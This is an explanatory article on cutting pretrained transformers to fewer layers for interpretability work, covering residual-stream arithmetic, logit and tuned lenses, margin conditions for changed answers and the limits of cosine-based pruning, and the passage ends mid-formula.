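# Does a pretrained transformer cut to fewer layers still behave like the full model? Layer truncation in interpretability experiments

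## What truncation is and why interpretability researchers use it

Layer truncation means keeping only the first layers of a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, truncate models because a shorter model takes less compute to run and has fewer parts to analyse. Some findings from the shorter model hold for the full model by construction, but others hold only if the two models behave alike, which truncation does not guarantee.

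### The decoder transformer

A decoder transformer predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

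After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream, a step known as the final normalisation, and multiplies it by a second large matrix, the unembedding. The result is one score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. With h₀ for the embedded text, n for the number of layers and Fₗ for everything that layer l adds, the whole model is:

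hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), for l = 1 to n

logits = unembedding × normalisation(hₙ)

The computation inside Fₗ differs between model families, but the sum has the same form. GPT-2 applies attention and then the MLP, while Pythia runs the two in parallel, as Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

### Truncation and other ways of removing layers

Truncating a model at layer k means computing h₀ through hₖ and stopping. A readout then turns hₖ into an answer. The researcher can apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding (the logit lens), add a learned correction before the unembedding, or train a new classifier. A truncated model therefore consists of a stack of layers plus a readout, and two researchers who cut the same model at the same layer can get different answers if they use different readouts.

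Interior layer removal deletes layers from the middle or near the end of the stack and keeps at least one later layer. Lad and colleagues did this one layer at a time. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) applies an iterative procedure to the 32-layer Llama3-8B and lists the removed layers by index. The layer after the gap receives a residual stream unlike those it received in training, and it passes the disturbance on. In a truncated model, every remaining layer receives its usual input, and only the readout receives unfamiliar vectors. A good score after deleting layers 20 to 24 is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform if cut at layer 19, because the pruned model still has the final layers that prepare its output.

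A milder operation keeps every layer but skips the attention or MLP sublayer in some of them. Like removing interior layers, this changes the input to the components that follow.

Early exit is closer to truncation because computation also ends partway up the stack, but the stopping layer varies with the input. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) describe it this way in *Beyond Depth Truncation* and compare it with layer pruning, which makes the same cut for every input. Unlike ordinary pretrained models, early-exit models have often had special training. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compares its own truncation results with early-exit versions of BERT, a model that encodes a whole text at once. Developers had fine-tuned those versions to jump from a middle layer to the output.

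Papers use the word "truncation" differently. In *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (2021), it means initializing a 6-layer GPT-2 with weights from a larger one and then pretraining it again. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) uses the term "top-layer dropping" for removing the top K layers, adding a task-specific layer and fine-tuning. Retraining of this kind can change the layers that remain, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence about what the original layers could do on their own.

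### What researchers gain from the cut

Truncation saves memory, but the share saved is smaller than the share of layers removed. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so its embedding and unembedding matrices together hold about 1.05 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers holds about 0.22 billion. Removing half the layers leaves both matrices in place, so the model keeps 57% of its parameters.

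| Layers kept | Parameters | Share of full model | Share if the unembedding goes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 billion | 100% | 93% |
| 24 | 6.29 billion | 78% | 72% |
| 16 | 4.54 billion | 57% | 50% |
| 8 | 2.80 billion | 35% | 28% |

At two bytes per parameter, the 16-layer version takes about 9 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the full model. A researcher who wants only activations (the intermediate numbers that the layers compute) can also drop the unembedding.

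Truncation also reduces running time. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide to a library for inspecting models, puts the speedup from stopping early at "often 2-5x" for large models when the analysis concerns only intermediate layers. The speedup is larger when the layer of interest is earlier in the model. An extreme case is the example in AI Safety Foundation's *store activations hook*, which collects activations from the first layer's MLP and stops the model there. The example is for a tool that trains sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations down into a dictionary of components and need a great many activations to do so.

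Saving activations also takes disk space. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability* puts activations from 32 layers on 2,000 samples at 256 gigabytes and recommends capturing at most three to five layers. Truncation saves space because the removed layers produce no activations to store, but a researcher can save just as much by running the full model and recording fewer layers.

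TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability work, has offered two ways to run only a model's first layers. The argument `stop_at_layer` ends a forward pass early and returns the last residual stream computed, according to the *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation. The count is exclusive, so 0 runs only the embedding and 1 runs the embedding and the first layer. The full model stays in memory with `stop_at_layer`, while the loading argument `first_n_layers` also saves memory because it loads only that many layers.

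The new loader in TransformerLens version 3 drops the `first_n_layers` argument, according to the library's migration guide. The option to stop early remains, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, but `start_at_layer`, which would let a researcher feed an edited vector into the upper layers, now raises an error. To load a model with fewer layers into memory, a researcher would probably use `hf_config_overrides`, which changes the model's configuration before loading. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that Transformers builds the model from this configuration, which includes the number of hidden layers. The new loader also accepts a model that the researcher has already loaded and shortened by other means.

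Two details of these tools can spoil a comparison. By default, the old loader centred the weights that write to the residual stream, while the new one leaves them unchanged, so the same model can produce different residual vectors for the same text under the two versions even though its predictions agree. Anyone comparing a short model with a full one should load both the same way. Stopping early also leaves the upper layers out of the key-value cache, which stores attention inputs so that text generation need not recompute them. The TransformerLens source code deletes this incomplete cache because it would corrupt later generation.

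The main gain for circuit analysis is a smaller search. A circuit is a set of components and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, counts a possible connection wherever the output of the embedding, an attention head or an MLP can reach a later attention part, a later MLP or the logits. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, has 2,041 such connections. Its first six layers have 553, or 27% of the total, because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the depth. Testing every pair of connections would take about 2.1 million experiments on the full model and about 153,000 on the six-layer version. The appeal of truncation is clear for Qwen3-4B, which has 43,993 connections. But a circuit found in the truncated model ends at that model's readout, and the full model may get its answer by a route through the missing layers.

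Researchers also use truncated models as parts of other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates an activation into English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the rebuilding half as a copy of the model cut after layer l, the layer that produced the activation, since the layers above l would not be needed. This copy is then trained further, so it does not stay identical to the original's lower layers.

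Finally, researchers use truncation to study depth. They cut the model at layer k, measure how much performance drops, and take the drop as a sign of how much the task depends on the later layers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, and examines whether truncation reduces accuracy more on datasets where predictions settle in later layers.

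Dau and colleagues object that such a fall mixes several causes. Truncation leaves fewer layers to add to the residual stream and less distinct computation, and it also gives the readout vectors from a distribution it wasn't trained on. They measured this last effect by fitting a temperature, a single number that divides all the logits, at each depth. A value near 1 means the model's confidence needs little correction. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an ordinary transformer, the fitted temperature rose from 1.03 at full depth to 1.91 under truncation, and miscalibration accounted for 16.5% of the apparent loss. In a recurrent model, which runs the same small stack of layers repeatedly, 1,000 steps of continued training at varied depths cut that share from 29.9% to 5.1%, while the same amount of training at a fixed depth barely changed it. This is good evidence that the readout had specialised to a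 single depth.

Temperature cannot explain a change in the top answer, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. *When Does Depth Help?* fits a separate readout to each layer. Later layers still supported somewhat more accurate classification, so a mismatched readout did not fully explain the advantage of depth in those models. A truncated model's failure with the original readout is still hard to interpret, because layer k may lack the answer or may hold it in a form that the unembedding cannot use.

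### What stays exact

Each hₗ is computed only from the output of the previous layer and the weights of its own layer, so hₖ doesn't depend on layer k + 1 or anything above it. Given the same input, the truncated model and the full model therefore have the same activations up to layer k, apart from small rounding differences if the two runs use different numerical precision or hardware routines. These activations include attention patterns, individual MLP neurons and the residual stream. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on layer 10, or tests whether layer 10 encodes the grammatical number of a noun, doesn't need layer 11 or any layer above it.

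A gradient measures how much a small change in one quantity would change another. Truncation leaves some gradients exact but can change others. The gradient of a layer-10 neuron with respect to a layer-3 activation passes only through the layers between them, so truncating the model after layer 10 doesn't affect it. The gradient of a logit passes back through every layer above the activation. In NDIF's guide, the model therefore computes its logits before gradients are taken from them. Gradients from a truncated model's logits describe that model's output and can point in a different direction from the full model's gradients.

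The guarantee applies only while both models receive the same input, so it can fail once they generate text. If the full model continues a sentence with "Paris" and the truncated one with "London", they process different texts from that point on, and their activations can differ even in the first layer.

### Three meanings of preserved behaviour

If a claim concerns outputs, the researcher has to decide what the shorter model should preserve. The weakest standard is accuracy, meaning that both models get the same share of questions right. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly can still disagree on 40 of them, if each fails on 20 that the other gets right. For interpretability, even an improvement in accuracy is a departure from the full model, because a truncated model that corrects the full model's mistakes cannot help explain them.

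A stricter standard is that the truncated model must give the same answer as the full model on each example. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far an encoder that makes decisions in one pass can shrink, reports accuracy and agreement separately. At 12 layers, its model retained 66.6% of its original accuracy and changed 40.6% of its decisions. Despite its name, the "relative accuracy" of Lad and colleagues is the share of predictions that match the original model's, whether or not they are correct. Senthil Kumar warns that accuracy alone does not show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs, and adds a comparison of whole probability distributions.

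Under the strictest standard, the truncated model must respond as the full model does when the input or the internals change. Suppose a test consists of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and both models answer "Mary". The full model might be picking the name that occurs only once, and the truncated model the name that comes first. They would agree on every sentence of this form, but given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the full model would answer "Mary" and the truncated model "John". Changing the internals can expose a similar difference. If a researcher disables an attention head in layer 4, later layers of the full model may compensate, which is known as self-repair, but a model cut at layer 6 has few layers left to do so. Explanations depend on this standard because a claim that some word or component causes a model's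 answer is a prediction about what the model would do if that word or component were different.

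## What the arithmetic guarantees

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the full model's last residual vector is the truncated model's last vector plus everything that the later layers add:

hₙ = hₖ + rₖ, where rₖ = Fₖ₊₁(hₖ) + … + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

The equation is exact in pre-norm models, which normalise the copy of the residual stream that each attention or MLP sublayer takes as input, but not the stream itself. According to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, pre-norm is by far the more common design among leading models.

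A model cut after layer k that keeps the original readout is the logit lens at layer k. It gives the same output as a full model whose layers after k all output zero, which is how Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for the later layers' output. If those layers add much the same vector whatever the input, the readout will have come to depend on that vector, and truncation removes it. Belrose and colleagues therefore begin their correction of the logit lens by adding a learned constant to hₖ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output does damage: deletion, where the model loses information about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components because it resembles the value for some other input or fits no input at all. On prompts like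 the Mary and John sentences, Li and Janson compared zero with the constant that did the least damage to GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much extra loss as zero did. They replaced one component at a time, so the figure may not apply to a whole stack of later layers. Still, a missing constant is one reason the unembedding can fail to use an answer that hₖ holds.

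### The condition for a changed answer

Suppose a task has two possible answers, "Mary" and "John". Many recent models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size s and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Let g be the vector of gains, and let w₁ and w₂ be the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John". If there are no bias terms, the gap between the two logits is:

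logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u · h) / s, where u = g × (w₁ − w₂), coordinate by coordinate

The dot product u · h measures how far h points towards "Mary" and away from "John". Since s is always positive, the model answers "Mary" when u · h is positive and "John" when it is negative. If m is the truncated model's margin u · hₖ and c is the later layers' contribution u · rₖ, then the full model's margin is m + c. Ignoring ties, the two models disagree exactly when c has the opposite sign to m and is larger in absolute value.

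| Truncated margin m | Later contribution c | Full margin m + c | Truncated answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.1 | Mary | Mary |
| +1.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 | Mary | Mary |
| +1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | Mary | John |
| −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | John | Mary |

The condition doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct, or on how much the later layers add overall. They can add a very long vector without changing the answer if that vector is nearly perpendicular to u.

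When a model chooses from its whole vocabulary, the condition has to hold for every rival answer, not just the runner-up. Suppose the truncated model gives three answers scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 before division by s, and the later layers add −0.2, +0.1 and +2.5. The first answer still scores higher than the second, 2.8 to 2.6, but the third now has the highest score, 3.5.

One run of the full model produces hₖ at every depth, so a researcher can calculate m for every possible cut without building any truncated models. Calculating c also requires running the later layers, so a researcher can use the condition to explain a disagreement but not to rule one out on inputs the full model has never processed. Attention in the later layers can make c large by bringing in information from other positions in the text that hₖ at the answer position did not contain.

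### Normalisation and confidence

The divisor s affects a model's confidence but, under the assumptions above, not its answer. In the second row of the table, if s is 2 in the truncated model and 5 in the full one, the truncated model's logit gap is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, which gives "Mary" a probability of 65% against "John". The full model's gap is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, which gives "Mary" a probability of 52%.

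*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes final-layer neurons that use this effect. Their output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so they lengthen the residual vector without favouring any particular token. The final normalisation then divides by a larger s, which shrinks the logits and spreads the probability more evenly. When Stolfo and colleagues fixed such neurons at their average values in LLaMA2 7B, the spread of the output distribution changed, but the top token rarely did. Truncation removes these neurons, which may be one reason truncated models can be overconfident.

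Because s changes from vector to vector, contributions to the logits do not simply add up. Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on a logit by holding s at its original value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with the true effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. It fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without the division. Margins measured before normalisation avoid the problem, since m + c is exact whatever the value of s.

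Bias terms can break the rule that s does not affect the answer. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing and adds a learned bias vector at the end. Subtracting the mean is harmless here because it only changes the direction u. The bias vector, however, adds a constant d to the logit gap:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u · h) / s + d

If u · h is 1.2 and d is −0.5, the gap is +0.1 when s is 2 and −0.1 when s is 3. A later layer could therefore change the answer by lengthening the vector, without adding anything along u. Such flips are probably uncommon, because they happen only when the two terms nearly cancel, and the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied had little effect on the top token in GPT-2 and Pythia as well. A researcher working with a LayerNorm model should still compare the actual answers, or include s × d in both margins.

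### Why similar vectors can give different answers

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even when hₖ and hₙ have a cosine of 0.995, the layers between them can change the model's answer. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and the second decides the answer, so that u = (0, 1). If hₖ is (10, 0.5) and hₙ is (10, −0.5), their cosine is 99.75 / 100.25 = 0.995, but the truncated model answers "Mary" and the full model answers "John".

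The large first coordinate raises the cosine but doesn't affect the answer. Something similar happens in real models. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two coordinates with such high variance that they dominate comparisons between layers.

Measuring the size of the change as well as the cosine still doesn't show whether the answer changed. If the later layers had moved the vector from (10, 0.5) to (10, 1.5), the change would have had the same length and the cosine would still have been 0.995, but both models would have output "Mary". The two cases differ only in the direction of the change relative to u.

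Cosine similarity can guarantee agreement if the researcher also knows the margin. The vectors with u · h = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, and the answer changes only when the residual vector crosses it. In the example, hₖ lies 2.9 degrees from this surface, so any hₙ within 2.9 degrees of hₖ (a cosine above 0.9987) must give the same answer. In higher dimensions, a random vector typically lies closer to the surface. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the typical angle is about 0.9 degrees, so a guarantee would need a cosine above 0.99988. This gives a rough idea of how close to 1 the cosine would have to be, though residual vectors in trained models are not random and many have much larger margins.

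Researchers who remove layers to make models smaller use much looser thresholds. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes layers as "idle" when the similarity between neighbouring layers exceeds 95%, so the vector can turn by up to 18 degrees at each layer. Cosine-based similarity commonly guides such pruning, according to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026). *SimDiff* (2026) adds two measures of how much a layer changes its input, one of which gives extra weight to large changes. None of these measures takes u into account.

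Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, give the reasoning for removing layers. If a block of layers returns nearly the vector it received, the next layer will still get nearly its usual input when the block is removed. They therefore remove the block whose input and output differ by the smallest angle. This is a sensible way to choose, since small changes to the vector should alter fewer answers than large ones. But it is a rule of thumb about averages and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will stay the same.

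In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any set of distinct labelled inputs, there is a transformer that gets every item right but gets every item wrong when the layer that changes its input least is removed. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small. The construction works because later layers amplify the small change, while the other layers make large changes to coordinates that don't affect the answer. Trained models need not behave like this, but in three trained models Hinostroza and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between the cosine similarity of a layer's input and output and the accuracy lost by removing the layer.

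Their proof covers removing interior layers, because it relies on later layers to amplify a small change. Truncation leaves no later layers, so a small change can matter only because of its direction, as in the two-coordinate example.

### From single answers to the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it is tied. The truncated model is tied where m = 0, and the full model is tied where m + c = 0. The two models disagree on the inputs between these boundaries, so their disagreement rate on a test set is the fraction of test items that fall there.

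Suppose a model classifies ten-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. Let p be the number of positive sentences in a review. If the truncated model's margin is p − 4.5 and the later layers always subtract 2 from it, the truncated model calls a review positive when at least five sentences are positive, while the full model requires at least seven. The two models disagree only on reviews with five or six positive sentences.

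Most reviews are clearly favourable or unfavourable. Suppose a test set of 1,000 has 480 reviews with at most two positive sentences, 480 with at least eight, and eight reviews at each count from three to seven. The models disagree on 16 reviews, or 1.6%. The same two models would disagree on 18% of a test set spread evenly over all eleven possible counts.

Suppose a researcher measures how much of a review must change before a model's answer does. The review starts with eight positive sentences. The full model's answer changes after two of them become negative, but the truncated model's changes only after four. The truncated model therefore overstates the required edit by a factor of two, even though the models agree on 98.4% of the original test set. Explanations based on small edits mostly involve inputs near the decision boundary, where ordinary test items may be scarce.

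How far the boundary moves depends on both c and how steeply the margin changes. Here each positive sentence raises the margin by 1, so a contribution of −2 moves the boundary by two sentences. If each sentence raised it by 4, the same contribution would move the boundary by half a sentence.

Later layers can also make the answer depend on a new feature of the input. Suppose they contribute −3 when the last sentence is negative and 0 otherwise. If every review in the test set ends in line with its overall verdict, this contribution only reinforces answers that were already negative, and the models agree on every item. But on a review with seven positive sentences and a negative ending, the truncated margin is +2.5 and the full margin is −0.5, so the models give opposite answers.

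### Why removing interior layers is different

In a truncated model, the researcher knows exactly what is missing: rₖ, the sum of vectors that the later layers added during a normal run. Removing an interior layer has a further effect. If layer j goes and the later layers stay, the final vector is:

h′ₙ = hₙ − Fⱼ(hⱼ₋₁) + the changes in the outputs of layers j + 1 to n

The last term appears because each later layer now receives a different input, which changes its output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that this term has no simple formula because each layer's output depends on earlier ones through normalisation, attention and the nonlinear part of the MLP.

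Suppose layer 10 adds 0.1 to a coordinate that has no effect on the answer by itself, and an MLP in layer 15 multiplies that coordinate by 30 and adds the result along u. In a normal run, layer 10's direct contribution to the margin is zero, but removing layer 10 also removes the 3 that layer 15 adds to the margin. Other later layers might offset some of this loss or add to it, and the researcher can only find out by running the pruned model. If the researcher instead cut the model after layer 9, c would include layer 15's contribution of +3, which can be measured in a normal run of the full model.

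Some versions of the logit lens remove interior layers, so the simple margin condition does not apply to them. Belrose and colleagues describe one such extension for GPT-Neo, a model family on which the plain lens works poorly. It keeps the final layer and applies it directly to hₖ. The final layer normally receives hₙ₋₁, so its output on hₖ is not one of the terms in the full model's sum.

Although the sum is exact for truncation, it only fixes the difference between hₖ and hₙ and doesn't require hₖ to be an early approximation of the final prediction. According to the same note, the logit lens isn't automatically a valid account of what a model is about to output.

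### Post-norm models

The original transformer, BERT and some current models normalise the residual stream itself after each addition, so a post-norm layer's attention part or MLP gives:

h_new = normalisation(h + output of the sublayer)

Each normalisation rescales everything that earlier layers put into the stream, so hₙ is no longer hₖ plus a sum of later outputs. Applying the unembedding directly to hₖ would also skip the gains in the later normalisations.

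Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer post-norm chess network. To read a prediction at layer k, they set the attention and MLP outputs of every later layer to zero but kept the later normalisations. The vector therefore still passed through two normalisations per remaining layer, or ten for a cut after the tenth layer. At each one, they kept the learned gain, recalculated the vector's mean and standard deviation, and set the bias to zero. Keeping the biases changed the puzzle-solving rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

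A version of the margin condition still holds for a post-norm model with an ordinary unembedding. With later outputs and biases at zero, each normalisation only subtracts a mean, multiplies by fixed gains and divides by a positive number, so the truncated model's answer still depends on the sign of a margin m along one fixed direction. The full model's margin is a × m + c, where a is the positive factor by which the later normalisations multiply m, and c is the contribution of the later layers and biases after their own rescaling. The factor a varies with the input. If a is 0.5, a truncated margin of +1.2 becomes +0.6, and a contribution of −0.7 is then enough to change the answer.

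Instead of an ordinary unembedding, Leela has a policy head, a small nonlinear network that combines the vectors for all 64 squares to choose the move. No single direction u determines the choice between two moves, so Sandmann and colleagues had to compare the moves themselves when they looked for puzzles that the network solves at an intermediate layer and then gets wrong.

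## Predictions read from intermediate layers

The logit lens gives the output of a truncated model with its original readout. Applying it at every layer during one run shows the top token for each possible cut and whether it matches the full model's. How often they match depends on the layer, the kind of token and, especially in the lower layers, the choice of lens.

### Plain and learned lenses

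nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. According to Belrose and colleagues, the predictions from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the final one. The lens worked less well on some later models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the token the model had just read, and this happened in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, given a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

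Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias towards some tokens over others. They averaged the probability it gave each token over a large body of text, did the same for the full model, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens could still be wrong at many positions, but its average probability for each token would be about right. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means the lens gives a typical token about a sixteenth of the probability that the full model gives it. The bias of Pythia 160M relative to Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, was only 0.0068 bits. The GPT-Neo measurement kept the model's final layer, so strictly it concerns removing interior layers, but it shows that an unadapted readout can get even word frequencies badly wrong.

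The tuned lens corrects the residual vector before the unembedding reads it:

tuned lens(hₖ) = unembedding × normalisation(Aₖ × hₖ + bₖ)

Aₖ is a square matrix and bₖ is a vector, and each layer has its own pair. At the start of training, Aₖ leaves hₖ unchanged and bₖ is zero, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the plain lens. Gradient descent then adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the full model's output and the lens's output, while the model's weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total. They found that a new unembedding took longer to train and often gave worse predictions. For a model as wide as Llama-3-8B, a new unembedding would have 525 million parameters, compared with about 17 million for one layer's correction.

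The lenses were trained to match the full model's output rather than to predict the next token in the text. A lens trained on the text itself could learn to predict things that the model never computes, and training it to match the model's output avoids rewarding this.

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, which measures how well a lens predicts the actual text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to an even choice among 20 tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the plain lens throughout, so much of the plain lens's error came from the readout. The tuned lens's perplexity also varied less between independently trained models and tended to fall with each successive layer.

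However, a lens can have low perplexity and still disagree with the full model. Suppose the next word in a text is "red". The full model gives "red" 40% and "blue" 35%, while the lens gives "red" 36% and "blue" 38%. The lens's perplexity on this word is only slightly higher, but its top prediction is "blue" instead of "red".

Li and Janson built another lens from their optimal constants. It keeps the layers above k but replaces their attention outputs with constants. The later MLPs still process the vector at the answer position, but no more information can arrive from other positions. Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constants that bring the output closest to the full model's. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, the lens needs at most 76,800 learned numbers per depth, while the tuned lens needs about 2.6 million. They report that their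 lens predicts the model's output better than earlier lenses and reflects the model's causal structure more faithfully.

Success with this lens at layer k would show that attention has already gathered the information needed for the answer. It would not justify cutting the model there, because the lens still uses the later MLPs. If this lens succeeds at a layer where the tuned lens fails, the later MLPs are probably transforming the vector in a way that an affine map cannot.

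### Which predictions settle early

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, ran the models on the first part of each, and recorded the top token at every layer. They also grouped tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

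At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% at the final layer. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most frequent, the final layer almost always replaced it.

If 75% of first-layer predictions are common tokens and a fifth of those are still the top prediction at the final layer, then about 15% of all paragraphs have the same common token on top at both layers. Common tokens are the final prediction for 33% of paragraphs, so nearly half of those final predictions were already in place at layer 1. A researcher who starts from the full model's answers would therefore conclude that the model often settles on common words very early. But when the truncated model predicts a common word, the full model disagrees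 four times out of five, and this rate matters more to a researcher who has only the truncated model's output.

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the average layer at which the full model's final answer first became the top prediction. Both models in the table have 32 layers.

| Kind of token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 20 |
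| Noun, verb or adjective in ordinary text | about 20 | about 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

The early arrival of determiners partly reflects the lens's bias toward common tokens. A lens that always ranked "the" first would be right at layer 1 whenever the full model's answer was "the", even though the model had not yet computed the answer. Gupta and colleagues also measured the last time a token enters the top position. This gives a similar ordering but doesn't remove the problem, because a lens that always ranked "the" first would have it enter the top position at layer 1 and stay there.

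On the factual questions, the first token of a three-token answer in Pythia-6.9B became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New" is in the text, for example, "York" is easier to predict. But the later tokens always followed correct earlier ones, because Gupta and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. A model cut at layer 20 that writes its own answer would often get the first token wrong and then continue from that mistake.

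The pattern was weaker for wrong answers. Longer wrong answers didn't need more layers on average than one-token answers, although their later tokens still tended to settle in earlier layers than the first. Researchers studying false statements therefore shouldn't choose a cut based on true ones.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options usually rose to the top of the models' predictions within the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which one ranked first. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving the models four worked examples and then a question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D, or from one of three other tasks. On MMLU, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept switching, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

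A sentiment classifier made by cutting such a model at three-quarters of its depth could appear to work, because it would answer with valid labels, even if it often disagreed with the full model. If it called every review positive and the full model called half of them positive, the two would agree only half the time.

A second experiment supports this account without relying on a lens. Gupta and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer position in an MMLU question with the corresponding vector from a sentiment question, taken from the same layer. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late layer. The depth of this switch matched the tuned lens's estimate in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the tuned lens put the switch too late, partly because it ranked "neutral", which was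 not an option, near the top.

### What the later layers contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked what happens when a model skips a layer. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

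relative change at layer l = length of (Fₗ normally − Fₗ with layer s skipped) / length of Fₗ normally

A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it did before, and 1 means the change is as large as the layer's usual contribution. They took the largest value over all positions and problems, since a model may need some layers only rarely.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what the layers after it did. Skipping one in the second half affected the layers after it much less but changed the output probabilities about as much. They conclude that the later layers work mostly independently of one another to refine the current prediction.

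Each later layer makes its own contribution to the output, and truncation removes all of these contributions. If the layers depended on one another, losing just one would cause much of the damage that truncation does. Even if each contribution is small, their sum can exceed the answer margin.

The results were different when Csordás and colleagues measured the effect on later tokens. They skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured what changed at the positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half barely affected the computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping layers in the first half.

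When the model predicts the word after "The capital of France is", the upper layers would therefore matter a great deal at "is" but little at "France". This suggests a compromise: running the earlier positions through only the lower layers and the last position through all of them. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it skipped only one layer at a time, and skipping forty together could have a much larger effect.

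Csordás and colleagues also applied the plain logit lens at each layer and compared the result with the final output. Around the middle of the model, the KL divergence began to fall and the overlap in top-five tokens began to rise sharply. This is about where skipping a layer stopped affecting later tokens. They call the second half's work refinement, but it includes bringing the full model's leading candidates to the top of the readout, and a cut at the midpoint would come before most of that happens.

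The midpoint doesn't hold for every model. Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, seemed to start combining information across positions only around layer 40. Before that, its layers mostly added information to the residual stream without building on what earlier positions had computed. Keeping only the first half of this model would remove the whole stage that combines information across positions.

A researcher might hope to cut more deeply when the questions are easy. Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems make more use of the later layers by computing a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance eₗ:

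depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

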